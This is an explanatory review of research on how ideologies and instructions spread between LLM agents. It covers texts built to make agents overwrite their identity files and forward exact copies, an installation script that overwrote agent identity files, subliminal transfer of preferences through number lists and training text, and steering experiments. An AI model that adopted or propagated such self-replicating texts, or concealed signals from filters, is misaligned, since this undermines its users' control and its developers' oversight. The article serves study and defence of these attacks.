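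There may be a third cause that doesn't depend on the agents' preferences. Suppose one agent retells the Chain of Minds without the rights, and another retells the rights without the custom of inviting the next agent to join. Only the first version, which keeps the invitation, reaches another agent, however faithful the second is to the original. Over many retellings, this process preserves the parts that lead agents to pass the belief system on, but does nothing to preserve the rest.

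Sperber's theory of attractors would predict this drift towards what agents accept, but to show that there is an attractor, different chains would also have to converge. It is more certain that counting carriers is not enough to measure how an ideology spreads. A researcher who counted only carriers would have reported that American supremacy was spreading steadily, even though the agents were telling one another about their operating system.

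### Why exact copies keep their content

Selection alone produced texts that resisted drift. Many of the texts that kept their content included a request that each recipient store and forward the exact wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a quine, a computer program that outputs its own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its identity file with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less readily, so with that model the wording spread in separate files.

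Exact copying works because it stops errors from adding up. When agents retell an ideology, each one has only the previous agent's version to work from, so anything lost at the third hop is lost for good. If they forward the text instead, the next agent gets the original even if the one forwarding it misunderstood it completely. The copied text includes the request to copy it, so the habit can continue, but one lapse may end it. If 95 percent of hops are exact, about 60 percent of ten-hop chains contain no lapse.

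Lapses matter less if altered versions spread badly. Papadopoulos and colleagues have some evidence on this from a related experiment with four texts that ask agents to carry out an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement in it, instead of adopting a belief. The researchers ran each text through 20 hops and deleted everything between hops except the identity file. All four texts survived. For two of them, altered versions appeared but soon died out, and most of the final copies matched the original. For the other two, changes accumulated. When the researchers tested the survivors in 50 new meetings each, some altered versions spread better than the original. One of these included a statement that later agents were free to change it.

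Exact copying greatly slows drift but doesn't end it. It also makes a kind of natural selection possible, because a version that spreads slightly better can become common only if the agents that receive it pass it on without paraphrasing it.

Requests to copy a text word for word and pass it on are easy to recognise, and a short warning about them made agents almost completely resistant. A text that agents retell in their own words is less conspicuous, but it is likely to lose its content within a few retellings.

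### Where the agent writes it down

In the action experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues also recorded where each carrier had stored the text and what happened when it next met someone. Of the agents that became carriers, 88 percent had put the text in their identity file and 12 percent had put it somewhere else. The results for the two groups, and for the original seed agent, were as follows:

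| Where the text was | Attempts that succeeded | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent's identity file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Another carrier's identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The gap between 55 and 17 percent exists mostly because carriers without the text in their identity file tried less often to pass on the belief system. Carriers with the text in that file made a real attempt in 77 percent of meetings, and the others in only 32 percent. When they tried, the first group succeeded 71 percent of the time and the second 55 percent. If the second group had tried as often as the first, it would have succeeded in about 42 percent of meetings instead of 17. The location of the text matters because the program shows the agent its identity file at every start, whereas the agent has to open any other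 file itself and may then treat the contents as old notes.

These rates can go into the formula from the theory of transmission, *R* = contacts × chance of passing on. Papadopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent condition, that the number of carriers grows if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents, where *p* is the chance of passing on. With *p* = 0.55, two meetings per carrier are enough, since *R* is then 1.1. With *p* = 0.17, it takes six. If every carrier meets four new agents, *R* is 2.2 when the text is in identity files and 0.68 when it is in other files, so the same text takes over in the first population and dies out in the second. For the mixture of files that actually occurred, the average *p* is about 0.50, and two meetings per carrier are barely enough.

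These numbers come from texts about actions, and the rates for ideologies could be quite different. The agents also chose where to store the text. Those that put it in another file may have been less receptive to it from the start, and this could explain the difference in rates better than the location does. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to put the same text in different files of otherwise identical agents.

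The disadvantage of storing a text outside the identity file may also depend on the program. In these experiments, agents had to open the memory file. OpenClaw itself loads that file automatically in private sessions, where a text stored there might be nearly as effective as one in the identity file.

The contacts in the formula were also unusually favourable, because the program connected two agents that mostly had nothing else to do and gave them plenty of time to talk. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested more realistic conditions by building a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents. A new agent read posts, one of which contained the text. If the agent stored the text, the program wiped the agent's context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let it post again. That post then had to convert the next agent. Even after long searches, the researchers found no text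 that got past this second conversion.

Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts influenced what they wrote. In one case, the original post described a simple custom for welcoming newcomers, but the convert's own post was a meditation on arriving, consciousness and fire that mentioned the custom only in passing. The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agent to do the copying and used an installation script that overwrote the identity file of any agent that ran it. With the script, the belief system spread from one agent to the next in about 60 percent of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash.

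The failure on the imitation network is encouraging but inconclusive, because a public post can have many more readers than a private message. A hundred meetings without a conversion would still be compatible with a conversion rate of 3 percent. If 50 agents read each post, that rate would give an *R* of 1.5. Small experiments therefore can't easily rule out an ideology that converts a very small fraction of a very large audience, though they can rule out one that converts half of the agents who meet it.

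The evidence shows that ideologies can pass between agents through messages and files, but it is a poor basis for predicting how they will spread in practice. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed this spread over many hops and in more than one model, using explicit criteria. However, they used texts selected to spread, placed the agents in nearly empty workspaces, and worked mainly with two models chosen partly because they were susceptible.

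### Signals that nobody can read

Models can also acquire a preference from training data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did.

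Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, students named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of answers when trained on numbers from an ordinary model, and in about 78 percent when trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. But the effect varied a good deal. It reversed for a few animals, and one of the three models showed almost no effect.

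The signal is hard to detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. But at least part of the signal can be very crude. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. These lists still produced between 40 and 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another model family.

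Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended heavily on the standing instructions. One student trained under instructions that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when tested under the same instructions, but in about 1 percent when the instructions called it Qwen. A preference that depends this much on one line of text is hardly a disposition in the sense used here.

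Tang and colleagues disagree about the training method, because they found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also disagree with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must start training from the same initial weights. According to that paper, unusual number frequencies can lead the student to prefer owls only if its internal structure links the two as the teacher's does. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different initial weights, even between Pythia and OLMo, though it was much weaker and less reliable. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14 percent did, and their typical gain was 2.5 percentage points.

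The effect is real, and by far strongest between copies of the same model, but it is much less clear whether an ideology could spread this way. Most experiments transfer a single preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) transferred specific phrases of several words by manipulating the teacher's internal activity instead of its instructions. Cloud and colleagues also reported transferring misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, which is closer to an ideology in breadth but isn't a connected set of claims. Each transfer also requires someone to train one model on another's output, which developers do routinely but two agents can't do by chatting.

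Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a version that works through conversation. In a given model, certain numbers are linked to certain animals. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B agent instructed to love the number 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tested all thousand three-digit numbers and picked the ten with the strongest effect for each animal. They told the first of six agents that one of these was its favourite number and that it should spread its love of the number, then had the agents talk in a chain, each with the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

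The effect reached the end of the chain but shrank on the way. The first agent named lions 20 times as often after conversations about the lion numbers as after conversations about random numbers. For the agents after it, the factor was 6.3, then 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. At the sixth agent, Weckbecker and colleagues could still distinguish the effect from chance for three of the ten animals they tested. The comparison with random numbers is necessary because talking about any number changed the agents' answers. The first agent named lions 427 times as often as an agent that had talked to nobody.

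Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether such numbers could make agents less truthful. They gave chains of three agents multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Some chains had talked about numbers chosen to raise accuracy and others about numbers chosen to lower it. Average accuracy differed between the two kinds of chain by 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. These differences were statistically significant but tiny in practice. Talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy by four to eight points, so the distraction did far more harm than the signal hidden in the numbers.

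The agents in the chain discuss the number 613 openly, and only its link to lions is hidden. Each agent that reads the number comes to favour lions because its own weights already associate the two. An agent running on a different model would receive the same number but lack the association. This makes the route poorly suited to spreading an ideology. The effect also weakens along the chain and nothing restores it, whereas an agent that adopts an ideology in the ordinary way can argue for it as forcefully as the agent that converted it.

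### Text that later models learn from

Agents also leave text in public posts, code comments and documents. If developers train a new model on that text, an ideology could pass into the model's weights. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention this possibility but did not study it. Unlike a file, which affects one agent and can be deleted, a change in the weights would affect every agent that runs on the model and survive every reset without a file. However, each hop would take as long as building a new model.

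Part of this route has experimental support. In some experiments, Tang and colleagues had a large model write documents that presented a certain animal as the one people love most. The documents looked like ordinary prose, not like instructions or quiz answers. A much smaller model trained on them acquired the preference, and the researchers then used it as a teacher. Its students wrote their own text and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next word. The researchers screened out mentions of the animal from this text, but the students still acquired the preference. The preference was thus passed on through training twice, first through readable text and then through signals that no reader of the text would notice.

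The way the documents expressed the preference sometimes affected the teacher and its students differently. When the documents stated it in the first person instead of the third, the teacher's preference became stronger, but its students picked up less of it. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but also reduced what the students learned. So the strength of a model's view doesn't reliably predict how much of it a student will pick up.

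The experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the claim that one model's prose can change another model's preferences. It doesn't show that the process would sustain itself, or that an ideology would spread this way through the training data of real models. They trained a very small model on documents they had made for the purpose, and the preference they studied was for an animal, not an ideology. In ordinary training, a few thousand posts by agents would be mixed with an enormous amount of other text, and developers would then train the model further to behave as they want.

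A simple model shows what that would take. Let *q* be the share of a model's training text that expresses the ideology. Suppose the model's agents express it *k* times as often as their training text did, and that agents write a fraction *a* of the next model's training text. If the rest of that text expresses the ideology at a constant rate *b*, the next model's share is

$$q' = a\,k\,q + (1-a)\,b$$

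As long as the shares are small, the ideology keeps growing from one model to the next only if *a* × *k* is greater than 1. If agents write a tenth of the training text, they have to express the ideology more than ten times as often as the text they learned from. With *a* still at a tenth, *k* = 5 and *b* at 1 percent, the share stops growing at 1.8 percent, nearly double *b*. Developers can lower *a* by filtering out text that agents wrote, or lower *k* by training the ideology out of each new model. A filter that removes only explicit statements of the ideology would leave any subliminal signal in the text.

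## Which kinds of content spread best?

When agents retell an ideology in their own words, some kinds of content may survive better than others. Content may also affect whether an agent wants to pass an idea on. Researchers have studied what survives retelling mainly with stories and news items. Most of the evidence on what agents want to pass on comes from texts that appeal to the agent's own memory, continuity or possible consciousness.

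### What survives a retelling

A transmission chain is a laboratory version of the game of telephone. A model is told to summarise or rephrase a text, then a fresh copy of the model is told to do the same with the result, and so on. Because every model has to pass the text on, the method measures how much of a message survives but can't show whether an agent would have chosen to spread it.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran such chains on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now many generations old. They used materials from five earlier experiments with people and asked the model to shorten each story, omitting information if necessary. They ran five chains per experiment, generally of three steps each, and counted the details that remained. The last column of the table gives the estimated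 difference in the share of details retained.

| Material | What survived better | Compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that went against them | 6 points |
| A girl's flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| A student's troubles | Social information, such as an affair with a professor | Nonsocial information, such as the weather | 32 points |
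| Consumer reports | Possible dangers | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically odd details, taken together | Other details | 8 points |

People had shown the same preferences in the original experiments. The model also added some negativity. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or robbing her. The model's summaries mostly gave such ambiguous details the more negative meaning.

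The largest number in the table, from the consumer-report experiment, is probably the least informative, because the model had to choose statements that would help a friend who wanted to buy the product. Any sensible adviser would mention that a running shoe can cause sprained ankles, so the result may reflect helpfulness more than a preference for threatening content. Statements that were negative but not threatening, such as a warning that the fabric may smell, beat neutral ones by only 7 points.

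Three of the experiments also used only one story each. If the negative events in the flight story happened to matter more to the plot, ChatGPT would have kept them for that reason, and running the same story five times wouldn't reveal it. The results reliably show which details ChatGPT kept in those stories, but they are only correlational evidence that it kept them because they were negative or social.

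The evidence on counterintuitive ideas is weaker still. In one of the myths, hairs on a character's chin turn into spiders, which is close to the kind of oddity that Boyer expected people to remember. But the 8-point advantage combines such details with negative and social ones, so it doesn't show how much the oddity contributed.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the model's preferences to its training text. People have long preferred to retell gossip and bad news, so the text contains more of both. If they are right, later training could weaken or reverse these preferences, and different models could have different ones.

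Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found differences between models. They ran chains of 50 steps on six models, starting from 20 texts by human writers, with five chains for each combination. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

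To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line for each property that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

If every further 50 steps work the same way, and *s* is between −1 and 1, the value eventually settles at *I*/(1 − *s*), wherever it started. This settling point is the attractor, and its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4, so the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after 50 steps and 0.29 after 100, while a cheerful one at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then 0.56.

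Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero. Harmful ideologies may not disappear as fast, because the measure detects rude language, and a courteous argument that one nation should rule the world would also score near zero. Positivity changed little when models rephrased a text, but its attractor was higher when they continued the text or took inspiration from it. In the two Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters, which a formula with a single resting point can't describe.

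Attraction depended strongly on the instruction. It was weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports rerunning a 15-agent telephone game with and without its original instruction to pass information on "as accurately as possible", and attributes the high fidelity of the original chains to that instruction. A preference for some kinds of content can only appear when the task leaves agents some choice.

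This may also explain why studies disagree about how long a chain needs to be. A model that must shorten a story can do most of the cutting in the first step, but a model that writes something new each time can keep drifting. Acerbi and Stubbersfield saw most of the change in the first step, while Perez and colleagues found that later steps often changed the texts further, especially under the looser instructions. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step but more toxic after nine steps.

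### Facts, doubts and feelings over a hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed each text through 100 chains of 100 steps on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two main models in the mind-virus experiments. They asked each agent to share the important parts of the message with the next agent.

One text was a 195-word news item about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 tracked details. By the end, about nine details (34 percent) and 50 words remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. If each step had instead removed 5 percent of the remaining details, 36 percent would have been left after 20 steps but less than 1 percent after 100. The agents seem to have cut the text down to a version that the next agent had little reason to cut further.

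The name of the city survived in every chain, and the mention of the city council survived in half of them. Dates survived about 35 percent of the time, and the result of the council's vote survived 30 percent of the time. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt typically disappeared within three steps. If ideologies behave like news items, agents should remember who is involved and what happened for much longer than the evidence for it. For example, they would still remember the rule in the never-delete belief after forgetting the reason for it.

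Some messages become less certain when a model retells them, even though retelling removes expressions of doubt. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all of them ended close to 4.4. The tentative versions became more confident, but the most assertive ones lost more confidence than the tentative ones gained. Since the versions contained the same facts, this is good causal evidence that the model pulls the tone of a text towards moderate confidence. A creed that presents some future as inevitable should therefore sound less certain after a few retellings.

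Disagreement also spread poorly. A text about data privacy attributed three views to different groups of people, and on average fewer than one of the three was still recognisable at the end. The agents wrote instead about frameworks and principles, often in numbered lists, which the original didn't have. A reader of the final text would be less likely to learn that people disagree, although the agents didn't strongly favour one side.

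The same researchers also tested arguments in competition. They wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and four about letting a controversial speaker visit a university. In each set, two arguments were of a kind that people tend to find strong and two of a weaker kind. When all four arguments in a set appeared in the same text, 25 percent of the key ideas in the strong arguments survived, compared with 14 percent in the weak ones. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

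Strong arguments had almost no advantage when each argument was passed on alone. The environmental case for apartment buildings kept 34 percent of its key ideas by itself but only 14 percent alongside its rivals. Because the argument was the same in both conditions, the experiment shows that competition caused the loss. Competition may also hurt weak arguments more than strong ones in general. The weak arguments lost 15 points on average and the strong ones 3, but with only eight arguments, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an ideology with many tenets should soon shrink to the few that agents find most convincing.

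Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about a career change, each with the same facts and a different emotion. After 100 steps, anxiety was still the main emotion in 96 percent of the chains that started with it, anger in 94 percent and joy in 89 percent. Hope remained the main emotion in only 32 percent and otherwise mostly turned into joy. Disgust remained in 4 percent and usually became hope or anxiety. An ideology based on fear might therefore keep its character longer than one based on moral revulsion, but the experiment used only one post for each emotion.

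The surviving anger was milder. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the angry posts rose from 1.3 to 2.2, while the joyful ones stayed close to 7. This is compatible with the preference for bad news in the 2023 experiments because the two studies measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived when good and bad ones shared a story, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the tone of posts that each had a single emotion. A summary can keep the passenger with the nasty cold, drop the free upgrade to business class, and still have a calm tone.

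When the researchers asked the last agent to share the message with a human reader, anxiety fell from 96 to 27 percent in a single step, and anger from 94 to 59 percent. Both mostly turned into hope. People who monitor a team of agents only through the summaries it writes for them could therefore get a more positive picture than the agents give one another.

### Ideas about the agent's own existence

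The stories and news items in these chains were unrelated to the models that retold them, but the mind-virus texts often address the reader directly as a being that could lose its memory. The seed text for AI welfare describes an agent that fears a small death whenever its context is compressed. Even the text about whales includes a request for each listener to share a fragile insight of its own before passing the song on.

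Such appeals can carry unrelated content. One action text contained a request to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and described this as a tradition that would outlast the agents' context wipes. An agent that accepted said it cared about building continuity across resets, not about the cryptocurrency. This suggests that the appeal to continuity persuaded it, but an agent's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused that choice.

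Comparing whole ideologies doesn't establish whether agents prefer ideas about themselves either. In the chain of short meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, AI welfare outlasted whale welfare, which is consistent with such a preference, but AI supremacy, which is also about agents, failed at once. The texts differed in many other ways, including how harmful they were.

A more promising approach is to look at themes that recur whatever the ideology. Papadopoulos and colleagues identified six:

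- **Resonance:** waves, echoes, mirrors and frequencies.
- **Protocols:** formal procedures and the establishment of order.
- **Consciousness or persistence:** the agent as a conscious being, or as the carrier of something that must continue.
- **Mock engineering:** technical-sounding claims, such as a percentage reduction in latency.
- **Nodes:** agents as parts of a network who must bring other parts into line.
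- **Convergence:** a great unity that is bound to come.

These themes might be common because they help a text spread, or because Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote and reworded most of the texts, tends to write this way. To find out, the researchers asked Kimi for ten new texts for each ideology and action and did not select among them. They then had Claude mark the themes in these texts and in texts that had done well under selection.

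If a theme helps texts survive, it should be more common after selection. If a share *p* of the new texts contains the theme, and the theme doubles a text's chance of surviving one round, its share among the survivors is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The third column of the table applies this formula to the shares in the second.

| Theme | New texts | Expected if the theme doubled survival | Selected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
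| Resonance | 29% | 45% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Mock engineering | 36% | 53% | 45% |
| Nodes | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| Convergence | 50% | 67% | 14% |

Overall, the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute their prevalence mainly to the model that wrote the texts. Resonance, nodes and convergence became rarer. But the comparison can't show whether protocols or consciousness help a text get selected. Those themes were so common from the start that even a strong advantage would hardly have changed their share, and the observed shares are close to what a twofold advantage would produce.

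The researchers' request also encouraged some of the themes. When they asked for new texts without mentioning context wipes or SOUL.md, the share of texts with themes of consciousness or persistence dropped from 96 to 53 percent. This category is partly practical, since an idea can outlast a context wipe only if agents save it. Because the category combines that practical concern with talk of consciousness, its frequency is weak evidence for the appeal of consciousness itself.

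With the reworded request, the node theme appeared in 47 to 96 percent of texts by Kimi and four other models (Qwen 3.5, GLM-5, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash). Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 12 percent for nodes and 1 percent for consciousness or persistence. Nobody knows why. Researchers could repeat the selection with Llama as the writer to test whether the themes become more common when they start out rare.

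### Taking the themes out

Removing the themes is a better test of whether they matter. In the team experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite the original texts in two ways, one without the themes and one that kept a focus on two of them. The second set served as a control, because the researchers had selected the originals for how well they spread, so almost any rewrite was likely to do worse. In teams of Gemini 3 Flash, both sets did worse than the originals, but the drop was typically larger for the versions without the themes, especially if the ideology was harmful. This difference is the best evidence that the themes help.

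In the chain of short meetings, texts without the themes also tended to spread less well, and again this was mainly true of harmful texts. American supremacy was an exception and spread better without the themes. The researchers then repeated the selection from scratch, with instructions to avoid the themes, and still found some texts that spread well.

Removing the themes from the action texts made little difference overall. Without them, the cryptocurrency advertisement became much less effective with Gemini 3 Flash, but a text that told agents to run an installation script became more effective with Claude Haiku 4.5. Another action text had hardly any of the themes to begin with, apparently because Claude, not Kimi, had developed it, but it still spread, so the themes are not necessary for a text to spread.

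The rewrites may also have removed some instructions to agents. The paper prints part of the text for Chinese supremacy before and after the rewrite. The original passage tells an agent that finds a certain log file to read it and continue the protocol, because the agent belongs to a network. The rewritten passage only tells the agent to create the file if it is missing. If other rewrites lost similar instructions, some of them may have spread less well for that reason.

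Together, these tests are causal evidence that the themes somewhat help harmful ideologies spread. The results for benign ideologies and actions are too mixed to support a conclusion. Because the researchers removed all the themes at once, the tests also don't show which themes are responsible for the effect. No separate test checked whether talk of consciousness helps an idea spread.

### Adding the themes inside a model

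Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to produce the effect without any text. They used two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B, because the experiment requires access to a model's internal activity. They ran each model on pairs of texts with the same belief and goal of spreading it, one with the themes and one in plain language. The average difference in activity between the two versions gave them a direction inside the model that should represent the themes. They could then add more or less of that direction to steer the model while it wrote.

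The model had a passion or belief, such as a love of books, and could only write or message another agent. The researchers asked it what it wanted to do. Gemma offered to put together a list of recommendations without steering, but when steered, it messaged another agent to recommend a novel. Both models sent messages substantially more often as the steering grew stronger, though Gemma's rate dropped once its output became incoherent.

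This shows that something in the steering direction makes models reach out, but not necessarily the themes. The themed texts may have urged agents more forcefully than the plain ones did to spread their beliefs. The direction would then partly represent the urging, and adding the direction would increase messages even if resonance and nodes had no effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Repeating the test with pairs matched for how strongly they urge agents to spread the belief could address it.

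The experiment also measured only whether an agent sent a message, not whether the recipient accepted it. If steering doubled the number of attempts and recipients were as likely to accept each message as before, each holder would produce twice as many new holders. But if steering also made the messages so strange that recipients were half as likely to accept them, the gain would disappear.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest two ways the themes could help an ideology spread. Models may associate this kind of language with spreading ideas, so an agent that reads it becomes more inclined to spread its own. The steering results fit that explanation. The language may also make a harmful ideology more acceptable by making it sound more appealing, which would explain why removing the language weakened the harmful texts more. In Qwen, the steering direction was most similar to directions for characters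 such as an oracle or a poet, and least similar to those for a student or an assistant. The themes may therefore draw a model away from its usual role, though similarity between directions doesn't show that this shift makes the model accept an ideology.

### The same themes outside the experiments

Similar language has also appeared outside laboratory experiments that select texts. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes "parasitic" chatbot personas that users carried from one AI system to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the personas shared some of the same themes and that the models also talked about persisting and spreading.

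Users passed these personas from one system to another, so each had to appeal to a user before it could spread. A persona's success may therefore reflect what users like more than what persuades models. The evidence is also only correlational, because there is no comparison group. If nine in ten of the personas that emerge in long chats talk about consciousness, about nine in ten of those that spread will too, even if the theme gives them no advantage. To test whether the theme helps personas spread, researchers could give new chatbots the text that users carried over, a version without the mystical language, or no text, and compare how often the persona returns.

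The "spiritual bliss" pattern occurs without humans passing it on. Anthropic described it in May 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When two copies of Claude talk to each other, the conversation tends to fill with talk of consciousness and resonance. Other models have their own recurring subjects in such conversations, and consciousness and resonance seem to be fairly common among those subjects.

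Conversations between two copies of a model tend to settle on these themes, but that isn't evidence that the themes spread better than other content. Both copies have the same weights, so neither needs to persuade the other, and no third agent takes up the idea. In Sperber's terms, the themes look more like an attractor, which conversations drift toward, than a contagion.

An attractor can still affect which ideologies last. If agents' conversations tend to drift towards consciousness, an ideology that is already about consciousness should lose less of its content. That would fit the AI-welfare chain whose late messages had dropped the position on AI rights but kept the "Chain of Minds". However, the drift is probably weaker when agents are less free to choose their subject. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction under looser instructions, and the library article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's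 chains stayed on topic for all 100 steps. Agents with a definite task may therefore drift towards these themes less than agents left to talk freely.

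## Do prestige, majorities and network shape decide what spreads?

Besides an ideology's wording, an agent may see who endorses it and how many do, and both can change while the wording stays the same. Banerjee and Moghaddas studied the effects of both using claims about the weather, such as that it will be 22°C in Boston tomorrow. A model can't know whether such a claim is true, the claim raises no moral question, and an experimenter can make it less plausible just by changing the forecast to a higher temperature.

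The agent read the claim and a line stating how many of its ten peers had accepted it, then answered ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next word a score before it picks one. Banerjee and Moghaddas took the scores for the two answers, ℓ_A and ℓ_D, and turned them into a probability of adoption:

$$p_{\text{adopt}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_D)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability of ADOPT, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88 percent. This probability was calculated for every number of endorsing peers from 0 to 10. The adoption threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability passes 50 percent, and it can fall between two whole numbers.

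The curve was S-shaped, as expected for a complex contagion. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The peers' reputation also mattered. With the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, a plausible forecast needed 3 endorsing peers if the prompt called them professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if it said they were known for spreading rumours.

The agent's own persona had an even stronger effect. Qwen agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after a single endorsement, while those with a sceptical or "hardened" persona never adopted either, even when all ten peers had. Only agents with the intermediate "trusting" persona took plausibility into account.

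This trusting persona was also the default in the other tests, and its instructions were to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless the claim was clearly false. The curve rises partly because the agent followed these instructions. But the instructions didn't specify how many peers are enough, so the differences between thresholds are more informative than the fact that agents conformed at all.

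### One scale for claims, sources and personas

Banerjee and Moghaddas then measured the threshold for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. A model that simply adds the effects of claim, source and persona explained 92 percent of the variation in thresholds. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a claim needs 4 peers, an unreliable source adds 3 and a warier persona adds 2, the model predicts a threshold of 9. In a separate analysis, a single underlying dimension captured 98 percent of the variation. Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret this dimension as coherence, meaning how well a new claim fits what the agent already believes, including its beliefs about the source and about itself.

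The best evidence for this interpretation comes from a different test, in which the researchers gave the agent a belief beforehand. An agent that had read about a record heat wave or a cold snap needed considerably more peers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C. The claim was the same, so only its fit with the agent's beliefs can explain the change. In a version about commuting times, an agent that had read news of gridlock needed fewer peers to accept a long commute and more to accept a short one.

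The 98 percent figure is evidence that the influences add up on a common scale, but not that they have a common cause. Before looking for a common dimension, the researchers subtracted each claim's average threshold. In the invented example, an unreliable source always adds 3 peers to the threshold and a warier persona always adds 2, so what remains after the subtraction is identical for every claim. One dimension would then capture 100 percent of the variation, even if source and persona worked through unrelated mechanisms. For how ideologies spread, the common scale may matter more than a common cause, because it means that more endorsements can make up for an ideology's poor fit with an agent's beliefs.

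### Clusters, and a consensus that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 agents in a network and made a few of them believe a claim. At each step, every undecided agent was told what share of its neighbours believed the claim, expressed as a number out of ten. An agent with two believers among its six neighbours, for example, would read that about 3 of its 10 peers had accepted the claim. The model's response then determined whether that agent adopted the claim.

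The claim reached an average of 67 percent of agents in a clustered network and 43 percent in a randomly linked network with the same number of links. In the clustered network, agents formed a ring and each was linked to its six nearest neighbours, so many of an agent's contacts were also linked to each other. The results overlapped a good deal. In a comparison of one run from each network, picked at random, the claim would have spread further in the clustered network about 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The gap was smaller with Mistral-7B, at 83 against 65 percent.

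This is the advantage that the theory of complex contagion predicts. Two believers side by side on the ring have several neighbours in common, and each of those neighbours sees two endorsements instead of one. (The two-step network in *Mind Viruses* slowed spread for a different reason, which is that the seed agent could reach only one teammate.)

Banerjee and Moghaddas ran this comparison with a borderline claim, a forecast of 36°C. Network shape can't make much difference to a claim that nearly everyone accepts or nearly everyone rejects. The same borderline claim could spread to almost the whole group in one run and hardly at all in another, so a single run would be a poor guide.

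They also tested whether a consensus would survive after the pressure behind it was removed. They gradually made up to 40 percent of the agents permanent believers, then gradually withdrew that status. The other agents could now drop the claim as well as adopt it. The groups needed considerable pressure to reach full adoption, except when the claim was very plausible, but they stayed there after all the pressure was removed. The difference between the groups' responses to rising and falling pressure was nearly four times as large for an implausible forecast as for a plausible one.

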